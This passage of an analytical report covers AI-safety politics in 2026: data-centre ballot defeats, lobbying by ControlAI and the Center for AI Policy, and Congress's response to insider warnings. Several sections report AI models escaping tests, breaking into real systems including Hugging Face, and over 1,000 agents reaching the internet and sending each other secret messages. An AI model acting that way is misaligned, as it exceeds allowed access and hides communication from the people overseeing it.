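Voters gave a much clearer verdict on data centres, choosing to restrict or reject them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio held 21 of the votes. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

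Some of the measures blocked a particular project, while others changed zoning rules or city charters before any developer arrived. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots group, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70 per cent of the vote.

These towns are not typical, because a question is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. But surveys of the wider public also found majority opposition. In NBC's exit poll, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found large majorities against them. In May, well before most of the campaign advertising, Gallup had found seven in ten Americans opposed.

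PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took tough positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all of which Republicans had long controlled. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium that would last until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Ruddock cautions that one issue seldom decides a statewide race, and that voters were also angry about prices, corruption and immigration enforcement. The local measures are better evidence of what people thought about data centres, because they covered little else.

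In the Piqua vote, residents knew which local officials had supported the project and could remove them directly. A member of Congress who votes on rules for frontier models faces a much vaguer threat from voters.

### Data centres, jobs and AI safety

In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of respondents said AI and data centres had a major or crucial influence on their choice for Congress, Stanciuc reports. Because the question combined AI with data centres, a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about engineered viruses could give the same answer. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) treated answers like this as proof that data centres had been a top issue. Taken at face value, the result would also be good news for AI safety campaigners, who have long had to explain why a popular cause seemed to matter so little in elections.

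The exit poll also let voters call several issues important. Earlier in the year, Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people on the importance of 39 issues. AI ranked only 29th, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's. The two results could both be right if anger about data centres grew over the summer and autumn, or if many people who care about AI care more about the cost of living.

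Campaigners against data centres mostly talked about the latter kind of problem. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, the journalist Adam Mahoney (2026) attributed the ballot results to anger over utility costs and pollution. In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat, linked data centres to affordability in general. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and feared for their jobs, and he also mentioned the fear that AI might "maybe kill us all". Each of these worries calls for a different law, though voters may have all of them at once.

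The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would not lower anyone's electricity bill or save a job. A legislator could satisfy many angry voters with rules on power prices and planning permission without ever voting for a safety audit. Similarly, in the 1950s the sponsors of the Colorado River project met most of the letter-writers' demands by giving up one dam. A moratorium on data centres would also affect companies that support safety laws. Stanciuc lists a 6,400-megawatt site in Texas, meant mostly for Anthropic, among the projects under construction when Hinojosa won.

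Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, expects the revolt against data centres to grow into "a much bigger AI earthquake" in American politics. It could, because people who have organised against a data centre already know each other and distrust the same companies. But while the election gave legislators good evidence that voters oppose data centres near their homes, it gave only weak evidence that those voters would punish legislators for voting against safety testing.

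### Is Public First an industry campaign?

White told NPR that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Critics can reasonably object that a campaign for regulation could help Anthropic's business. Anthropic already publishes safety plans of the kind that the new state laws require, so these laws may cost it less than they cost a rival with weaker practices. Kovacevich suggested that Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws.

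Anthropic said it made the gift because "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing regulation, while few organised efforts supported it. The laws that Public First defends also apply to Anthropic, which has to file the same reports as OpenAI and face the same penalties. Carson said that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also donated to Public First Action, which would be odd if the group existed to help one of their competitors. Stewart and Carson come from different parties, and Carson was already campaigning for AI regulation through Americans for Responsible Innovation.

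These are good answers to the charge that Public First is simply Anthropic's lobbying arm. But they do not remove the conflict of interest, since a company can sincerely want a law that also helps it commercially. The ban on using Anthropic's $20 million for elections is only limited reassurance, because money given for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Leading the Future has a similar but more obvious conflict, since its donors have invested in the companies it wants Congress to regulate lightly.

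A legislator can learn little about constituents from either network's spending. A $15 million campaign can come from a handful of donors, while the charter amendments in Ohio needed thousands of voters. Public First says polls show overwhelming support for guardrails, and it is probably right, but a legislator cannot tell from its advertisements how many people in the district care. Public First could answer part of the objection by publishing a full list of Public First Action's donors.

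## Campaigns to persuade legislators of extinction risk from AI

ControlAI, an advocacy group that began lobbying the British Parliament in late 2024, tells legislators that AI could kill everyone. Most of the groups behind the state AI laws talked to legislators about safety plans, children or cloned voices. ControlAI is concerned about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. According to its *Superintelligent AI*, companies could build superintelligence before 2030 and nobody knows how to control it, so governments should ban its development.

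Hall and Deardorff found that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. ControlAI could not start with allies, because most legislators had never heard its argument. It had to persuade them first, then get them to state their agreement publicly.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

In December 2024, a ControlAI team of about three policy advisers with no contacts in Parliament began asking to brief members of both houses. At each briefing they explained the danger and asked the legislator to sign a public statement. Signatories accept that AI poses a risk of human extinction, call superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems. ControlAI publishes their names, so a hesitant MP can see which colleagues have signed. It also gives members of the public online tools for writing to their representatives.

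ControlAI reports that about half of the British legislators it briefed went on to support its campaign, giving it more than 110 supporters by the end of 2025. By the following spring it had 125, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment posted on a forum about effective charity, ranks the campaign among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics.

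Half is a high success rate, but it covers only legislators who agreed to a meeting, and those who expected to dislike the message probably declined. The signatories make up fewer than one in ten members of the two houses. They asked for binding regulation, which could mean no more than safety tests, while ControlAI wants a ban. A politician can support the general aim and later oppose any particular measure, as with the House's nuclear freeze resolution in 1983.

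By spring 2026 the campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords and one proposed amendment, but no change in the law. In March, eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru had proposed the amendment, NC12, to a government bill. They included John McDonnell, from the left of Labour, and Sir Desmond Swayne, from the right of the Conservatives, both of whom had signed ControlAI's statement. The assessment describes NC12 as the first time Parliament had considered binding powers aimed at catastrophic AI risk, but the Commons had not yet discussed it. Such amendments seldom become law unless ministers accept them, though they can make ministers state a position.

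ControlAI says on its home page that legislators signed partly because they had received thousands of messages from the public. Its British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, or about 15 for each of the 650 MPs if none went to the Lords. The claim is plausible, because similarly small numbers of emails and calls appeared to change votes in the New Hampshire and Michigan experiments. But an MP who got 15 emails and then a briefing could have signed because of either. ControlAI could test whether the emails matter by choosing at random which MPs its supporters write to first, then comparing how many in each group accept a briefing and sign.

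### ControlAI in the United States

Connor Leahy leads the American campaign, which also combines briefings with constituent mail. ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, and over 195,000 messages asking elected officials to support a ban on superintelligence. The briefing total counts members and staff together. ControlAI's home page gives the number of legislators who support its campaign in Britain and in Canada (more than 30), but not in the United States.

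The messages are a small part of what Congress receives. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, including calls, emails and requests for tours. For each of the 535 members, that is

81,000,000 / (535 × 52) ≈ 2,900 a week

which is close to the 3,000 that *Writing Your Representatives* guessed. If ControlAI's supporters had sent all 195,000 messages to Congress within one year, each member would have received about seven a week.

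Seven messages a week might still matter to an office that otherwise hears little about the subject. But they come from fewer people than the total suggests. By ControlAI's count, about 30,000 people in the two countries sent 160,000 messages in 2025, or roughly five each. Staff may also doubt how much the senders care, because messages that take little effort can seem less authentic, as Neblo told the same subcommittee.

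### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy made a similar case to Congress from 2023 to 2025, but asked for a specific law. Its model bill would have required developers of the most advanced systems to undergo private audits, and let a new government office block a system if its audit was inadequate. Four volunteers with no political experience started the group. With an average staff of about six, it held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, according to its executive director, Green-Lowe.

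The centre estimated that an average congressional aide had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so one half-hour meeting could double that time. Green-Lowe was startled by how many staff had never heard that AI might endanger the public on a catastrophic scale. Green-Lowe also wrote that the centre met most of the aides responsible for AI policy about once a quarter, but its total of 406 meetings suggests a narrower reach. Spread evenly over the centre's life, that many meetings would allow quarterly visits to only 50 or 60 people.

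The centre also brought constituents to Washington. In February 2025, teams from 14 universities demonstrated AI risks to congressional staff, and Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour. Green-Lowe thought that offices paid more attention to their own constituents, and that twenty student groups together were harder to dismiss than one, which could look naive. The centre planned to bring hundreds of volunteers that autumn, including teachers and firefighters, which would have answered the objection that AI safety students are not typical voters.

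The centre's clearest results came from helping with legislation. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, including one that strengthened the powers of a safety office, but none of the bills passed. Green-Lowe did not name the offices because naming them would have seriously breached Washington's norms. The centre also endorsed about a dozen bills. One of the questions offices asked most often in its meetings was what some other group thought of a proposal, because they prefer to back bills that can pass. Yet the centre was the only organisation listed in support of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million measure to help laboratories check who was buying synthetic DNA.

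The centre closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Green-Lowe argued that donors who cared about AI safety spent too much on research and too little on advocacy. Some donors feared that poor lobbying could make AI a partisan issue or lead to a bad law. People familiar with the funding also blamed the centre for hiring too quickly, putting people in jobs that did not suit them and lacking technical expertise. Two of its founding team had left early after disagreements about direction. Former staff conceded that nobody really knew how much difference the centre had made.

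These explanations are compatible. A group whose best work is confidential edits to failed bills will struggle to convince donors, however good the edits are. ControlAI's signatures are much easier to count, which may help it raise money even if they don't make a law more likely.

Green-Lowe had expected that after a "warning shot", staff who already knew the centre would ask it for advice. But the centre had been closed for about a year when AI models began breaking into other companies' systems in 2026.

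### The warnings of September 2026

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from tests and gained access to real computer systems. In July, roughly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to develop ways to slow automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The letter came before the resignation that drew most of the attention.

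On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his shares in the company. Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) instead reports more than 100 million views over several days, which is more likely because one person can view a post many times.

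Fortune (2026) counted at least five resignations or mass statements about safety from leading AI companies since 2023, including Coxon's. Coxon's differed because people still working at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours.

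Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days of the resignation. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Solender's *Scoop* (2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, drafted a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session until it had moved safeguards forward. In another letter on 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans asked House leaders to advance existing AI bills immediately.

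### The kill switch and the proposed ban

Members could turn to two bills that dealt directly with losing control of AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act. News accounts differ on its scope. According to Solender, it would make developers build a way for humans to slow or shut down any AI system. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) says this duty would apply only to developers of the most powerful systems. *Congress Wants a Kill Switch for Rogue AI* (Dragu, 2026) emphasises the federal government's power to shut down models that could cause catastrophic harm.

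A similar requirement had been among the most controversial parts of California's SB 1047, so Republican sponsorship in 2026 suggests that the idea had become more respectable. Moran still sounded cautious, writing that "we need AI to flourish". A shutdown requirement protects people only if someone notices the problem in time and controls the computers running the model.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. The bill is close to what ControlAI asks its American supporters to demand, but the similarity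 does not show that ControlAI persuaded either sponsor. To enforce a ban, regulators would need a legal test for superintelligence that they could apply before anyone had built it.

Senators were discussing a third measure, which would require companies to test for catastrophic dangers and report them. The News International credits Coxon's resignation with uniting Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, behind such a bill. That would be a striking change for Cruz, who had led the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws. But eNCA reported three days later that nobody had published the bill's text, so the News International article is weak evidence of what the senators had agreed to.

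### Why Congress left without acting

The House had only four working days left before a recess of about six weeks for the midterm campaign. House leaders could have changed the calendar, as Luna and Liccardo asked, but Johnson told CNN that an emergency session to regulate AI would make America "lose the race to China". He preferred a meeting between Congress and the heads of the AI companies.

President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His administration had already introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models in August, though its terms were unclear. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, also rejected the extinction warnings. With Republicans in control of both chambers, supporters of regulation had no obvious way to get a vote without Johnson or Thune.

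Many Republicans distrusted the warnings because they distrusted the companies. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found that some thought the talk of apocalypse was a way to make money. This suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive asks for rules that smaller competitors may find harder to follow, but it is less convincing when applied to Coxon, who gave up shares to speak out.

Democrats were divided too, with some supporting Sanders's ban and others wanting safety reviews or mandatory reports. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. Democrats who wanted a law could expect a better chance of passing one in 2027 if they won the midterms, and several were already talking about AI as a priority for the next Congress. They could still have supported a bill in September,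 but waiting gave them more control over its contents.

Responsibility for AI is also scattered across committees on security, jobs, energy and consumer protection. Lieu and Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted a select committee to bring these subjects together. The committee Democrat who doubted Coxon liked the idea because such a panel could study AI so that other members' staff would not have to. This fits the Center for AI Policy's estimate of how little time those staff had.

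### Calls and emails to Congress

The warnings also gave campaigners a reason to ask people to contact Congress. 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* gives constituents a telephone script for supporting the Kill Switch Act, the superintelligence ban and a dedicated AI committee. 5 Calls asks callers who reach voicemail to leave their address so that staff will count the call. *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* doesn't include the number of people who used the script.

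Congressional offices seem to have published no figures on AI calls or emails that month. They did publish figures in February 2025, when people called to protest the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies. PBS's *Senate offices receive unusually high volume of calls in Trump's first weeks* reported on an internal memo warning that callers might get a busy signal. Senator Lisa Murkowski said the Senate was receiving 1,600 calls a minute, up from the usual 40, according to Roll Call. At that rate, the Senate would receive as many calls in two hours as the total number of messages ControlAI reports.

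If constituents had called about AI on that scale, reporters would probably have noticed the jammed lines. A smaller wave, of a few hundred calls to each office, could easily have gone unreported. The public record therefore doesn't show whether constituents wrote in large numbers after Coxon resigned, let alone whether their messages changed anyone's mind.

### Insiders, constituents or earlier briefings

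Coxon's resignation on 8 September came too late to have prompted either of the two main bills. Dragu was already writing about the kill switch on 24 July. On 10 August, Rep. Casar (2026) asked Johnson for public hearings with AI executives, citing the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced the proposed ban on 3 September.

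The hacks are a better explanation. Sen. Bernie Sanders cited them when he released the bill, including an incident in which over 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and sent each other secret messages. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), the letter of 16 September followed the attack on Hugging Face and subsequent warnings from industry insiders. The hacks were also easier to believe than a prediction because they had already happened.

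Coxon and his colleagues are probably the reason so many members spoke out in the same week. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger had a lobbyist's obvious interest in being believed. Coxon had just lost money by speaking, and Hubinger was criticising his own employer. But OpenAI was also lobbying that week. LaCasse cites a report that the company contacted congressional offices on 9 September and urged members to act, so some of the response may have come from ordinary inside lobbying.

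The insiders had less effect on what Congress was ready to pass. The only AI-related bill that Johnson scheduled for the following week was meant to stop data centres from raising household energy costs. Voters had shown their anger about data centres in local disputes across the country. This suggests that House leaders were paying attention to constituents, but on a different issue from the one Coxon had raised.

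Members' letters and statements cited the hacks and the experts, not mail from constituents. This is only weak evidence that constituents had no influence, because few politicians admit to acting out of fear of voters. Senators who voted against Bork also preferred to credit the hearings and their own judgement. Some members who spoke out were weeks away from an election and may have wanted to be on record before anything worse happened.

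Earlier briefings could have had a less visible effect by making the warnings sound familiar. Some members were already uneasy in April, before the hacks. Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable that turned to fears of destruction, although members also raised more immediate problems, such as fake pornography and federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. ControlAI and the Center for AI Policy had together held hundreds of meetings with Congress, so they may have helped spread the concern.

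But members who accept a briefing are often interested already. Foster, who visited the Center for AI Policy's exhibition and later campaigned for a House committee on AI, is a physicist by training and may have needed little persuading. To measure the effect of the meetings, a researcher would need to know which offices the groups had briefed, and when, and compare their responses in September with those of similar offices that were never invited. Neither group seems to have published a list of its briefings, and Green-Lowe declined to name even the three offices that accepted the centre's edits.

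## The dispute over building a mass movement for AI safety

ControlAI and the Center for AI Policy tried to persuade legislators in individual meetings. Some campaigners think such meetings achieve little without the support of a large, organised public, while others think trying to organise that public would do more harm than good.

### Leicht's case against a movement

The policy writer Anton Leicht makes the fullest argument against a movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). He argues that people join movements because of a broad idea and a specific demand, and judge success by whether they win that demand. If the leaders change the demand, members may feel betrayed and the movement may split. But the right AI policy depends on technical facts that keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are and how developers divide computing power between training models and running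 them. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would now have an unworkable demand.

Other movements can change course because they can measure results. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits, since anyone could check whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction from AI this way. Some apparent victories might be harmful, for example if a developer stopped releasing its best models but kept using them internally.

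Leicht therefore expects a movement to drift towards causes that are easier to explain, such as inequality, the environment or dislike of technology companies. Legislators could then satisfy the movement with laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk. The nuclear freeze partly supports this view, since House members could vote for the freeze and for a new missile in the same month.

Leicht also worries that politicians will discount voters recruited by a donor-funded campaign. A politician who hears from 5,000 worried voters cares mainly about the much larger number who may feel the same way, and recruited voters are poor evidence of what others think. Leicht thinks the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws failed because politicians believed the opposition was spontaneous. This example partly weakens his argument, because Encode and other groups had helped to organise the opposition. But the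 Washington Examiner later used the funding of Encode and the Secure AI Project to cast doubt on their work in Republican-led states, which is the kind of attack he predicted.

Leicht would prefer many narrow groups, each speaking for people with their own stake in AI, such as artists or workers. He praises Encode for combining its identity as a youth group with work on laws against child sexual abuse material.

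### Elmore's and PauseAI's case for one

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that AI safety groups were neglecting half of the available methods. They had relied on inside lobbying because the public used to dismiss AI risk as science fiction, and ChatGPT had removed that reason. She wants a global pause on frontier models until it is safe to continue. Under a pause, developers would have to show that a model is safe, whereas critics now have to show that it is dangerous. She also thinks the demand is hard to misread, while "regulate AI" can mean almost anything and "align AI" takes too long to explain.

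Critics complain that such demands are not specific or realistic enough. She replies that movements tell legislators what a law should achieve, and legislators and their advisers draft it and work out the details.

PauseAI, a separate organisation with groups in more than 15 countries, argues that legislators need an incentive to act on AI safety. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing and believes it, but does nothing because acting would mean fighting a powerful industry and no constituent has written to her about AI. They say that a real member, Saskia Bricmont, told them in February 2026 that she agreed with them but wanted to see more public support.

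The alarm in Congress in September 2026 led to no law, which partly fits this account. But more letters might not have changed the result, because Republican leaders controlled the legislative calendar.

PauseAI is also far from having the constituency it describes. It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and its largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. By comparison, a petition against a single proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The London marchers also did not stick to one simple demand. According to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), their coalition asked for binding citizens' assemblies and stronger safeguards as well as a global pause on frontier research.

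PauseAI lets its national groups act independently, but it can withdraw their right to use its name to prevent drift. It has no such control over PauseAI US. A commenter on PauseAI's post wrote that each organisation's reputation will affect the other's, whatever disclaimers they publish.

Da Rui and Fournes say they would support a better policy than a pause if one appeared, but that a movement cannot rally behind a long list of options. In saying this, they concede much of Leicht's argument. The remaining disagreement is whether a pause will still be the right demand in a few years. A pause should stay relevant longer than a limit on computing power, but someone would still have to decide which systems it covers.

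### Violence and disruptive protest

Leicht fears that politicians will blame careful researchers for what protesters do, because few outsiders can tell the groups apart and some of the groups may share funders. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist, said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI, allegedly made a threat. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), the man police arrested had written about extinction risk and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum.

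PauseAI condemned the attack and forbids members to do anything illegal in its name. Supporters of a movement also say that political organising gives frightened people something lawful to do. Transformer points out that decades of warnings about climate disaster have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because some AI campaigners say that a few named companies could kill everyone within years, which gives an angry believer a target and a reason to act soon.

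Violent language can also embarrass insiders. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, little more than two weeks into his job, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

The evidence on non-violent disruption is more favourable. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, but Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that it had drawn attention to home insulation and helped more moderate groups. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a randomised trial in which researchers showed 2,573 British adults a news article about a disruptive environmental protest, drawn from a random sample of 100, and compared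 them with 649 adults who had read none. The articles made the environment more salient to readers, and their effects on opinion were mixed but mostly positive.

That trial concerned a cause that most people already understood, and it measured people's opinions just after they had read one article. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public clearly distinguishes between the two groups, which he thinks is unlikely for AI safety.

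### A coalition about jobs, children and power

Some campaigners agree with PauseAI that public pressure is necessary but doubt that extinction risk will produce it. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will eventually deal with AI and that whichever constituencies organise will shape the law. He wants AI safety advocates to join people who are already angry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He thinks these problems all arise because a few unaccountable investors and executives are gaining enormous power. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute similarly argues in the institute's *Facing a changing industry AI activists rethink their strategy* that government policy will not change unless people see how AI affects their material lives.

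Leicht objects that if an alliance campaigns on every concern about AI, extinction risk will be dropped before a law passes. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that people who understand the subject poorly would overwhelm such an alliance, citing the argument over data centres' water use as an example. Transformer answers that extinction already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so legislators may not address it at all without a coalition.

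Both sides can cite events from 2026. Anger about data centres grew out of local disputes, and politicians noticed it sooner than they noticed AI safety. But the bill that House leaders scheduled after Coxon's resignation dealt with household energy costs rather than AI safety, the kind of substitution Leicht expects.

Rogers thinks climate groups can disagree about tactics and still work together because they share the goal of limiting warming. AI groups have no such shared goal. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes them as split between those who work on immediate harms and those who work on the risk of human extinction. The coalition against federal preemption held together while it had one proposal to oppose, then began to divide over Trahan's bill.

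### Which messages move people

Several experiments have tested whether extinction is a poor message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each message therefore came up about 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3 times per person. In its simplest form, the score for a message is

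score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

so a message that people chose as best and worst equally often scores zero. Messages about jobs did best, followed by children. Extinction did worst overall, and finished last or second to last in most demographic groups.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They argue that the nuclear freeze movement, an apparent counterexample, drew huge crowds over a threat of mass death because Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War had made nuclear war part of living memory.

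This kind of survey can only rank messages, so one of the six themes would have to come last even if all six moved people strongly. Respondents were also guessing what would make them act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw politics as the answer, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a plan to show people different AI harms and record whether they acted, for example by signing a petition. The results, published in March 2026, covered 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Job losses fared worse than in the American survey, perhaps because worry does not always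 lead to action, though the two studies also differed in country and method.

A weak message can still do some good. In experiments with about 10,800 Americans and Britons, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about extinction raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who favours a mass movement, people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent more supportive of federal regulation. Those figures probably overstate the material's effect, because people who have just read a warning may tell the researcher what the researcher hopes to hear.

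The AI hacks of 2026 gave campaigners a new message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on a dial as they listened to a script. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. In August it described the Hugging Face hack instead. Most participants had never heard of the hack, many were horrified, and they no longer found catastrophic risk far-fetched.

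Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the hack, then future catastrophes, and ending with specific laws. The firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the hack may not be the only cause of the improvement, and a few focus groups cannot show how the whole country would react. Participants in July had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for incident reports or a kill switch without first convincing people that AI could cause extinction.

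The effect of the Hugging Face story fits the results of an earlier experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that stories about an identifiable victim of AI raised concern more than statistics did, apparently because readers found the stories more vivid.

All these studies used surveys or focus groups, where people may behave differently than they would at home. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial on about 350,000 Facebook users. People had said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions and pictures of local floods worked better.

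### Protests against genetically modified crops

Europeans largely stopped genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s without waiting for a disaster, so the case appeals to people who want to pause AI. Charlie Harrison, who also estimated the influence of nuclear protests, spent 70 to 80 hours researching this history for *Go Mobilize* (2023) and surveyed six expert historians.

In the mid-1980s few Europeans knew what GM technology was. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. GM crops had just arrived in Europe, but press coverage also surged after the outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved GM food. Several countries then banned crops that the European Union had approved. Campaigners pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. The British chain Iceland did so in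 March 1998, and other big chains followed within about a year. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which stopped approvals across the Union until 2002.

Harrison found no protests that drew tens of thousands of people, but the campaigners had other advantages, including green parties in government, allies among farmers and religious groups, and national governments that could act alone. In 2023 AI protesters had few comparable allies, which was the main reason Harrison thought a pause was unlikely in the short run. Sanders and Casar have since sponsored a bill that includes a pause.

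Harrison advises AI protesters to talk about injustice and name the people responsible, as protesters against genetically modified crops did when they called the seed company Monsanto "Monsatan". A slogan about a 10 per cent chance of extinction doesn't identify anyone responsible. Harrison also recommends allying with artists, and warns that sabotaging chip supplies would drive supporters away.

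The study distinguishes a "warning shot", which demonstrates a real danger, from a "trigger event", a highly publicised shock that mobilises people. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), Social Change Lab had listed the lack of a trigger event as one reason AI had no mass movement. The Hugging Face hack was a warning shot, but it was not yet a trigger event, because most of Engagious's participants had not heard of it weeks later. Coxon's resignation got far more attention, though no mass protest seems to have followed.

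Shoppers lost almost nothing by refusing GM food, whereas many people already find AI useful. Harrison also thinks fears about AI are better founded than those about GM crops were. If so, the GM case shows that a movement can stop a technology without being right about its dangers, which should trouble anyone who shares Leicht's worry about misguided demands.

### Pressure on companies

Campaigners can also pressure AI companies directly. Animal welfare groups won about 3,000 new corporate policies in a decade, including promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Of the companies whose cage-free deadline had passed, 88 per cent had kept their promise. Some groups advised companies politely, while others threatened them with protests and bad publicity.

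One campaigner who had worked on these pledges suggested that a company gives in when

cost of resisting the campaign ≥ cost of meeting the demand

Switching to cage-free eggs raises a restaurant chain's costs by a modest and predictable amount, but an AI developer that stopped training new models could lose its whole position in the market, a greater loss than any protest could cause. *Go Mobilize* reaches a similar conclusion, partly because developers were already losing money on their models and so cared less about short-term sales.

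Companies are more likely to accept demands that require little sacrifice. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video, after 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. The protesters who marched on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 wanted chief executives to promise a pause if every other developer agreed to one. A company could make that promise and give up almost nothing, but the promise would have no effect until its rivals made it too.

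Campaigners also need pledges specific enough to check. An egg pledge can refer to an industry standard, but a promise to develop AI responsibly doesn't commit a company to anything in particular. The audit laws that California and Illinois passed in 2026 may eventually give campaigners a standard to cite.

### Visible harms, simple demands and dated votes

In the earlier campaigns, groups did best when people could see the harm, when the demand fitted in a sentence, when someone had to vote yes or no on a known date, and when the parties had not yet taken sides. The strategies for AI safety differ on all four points:

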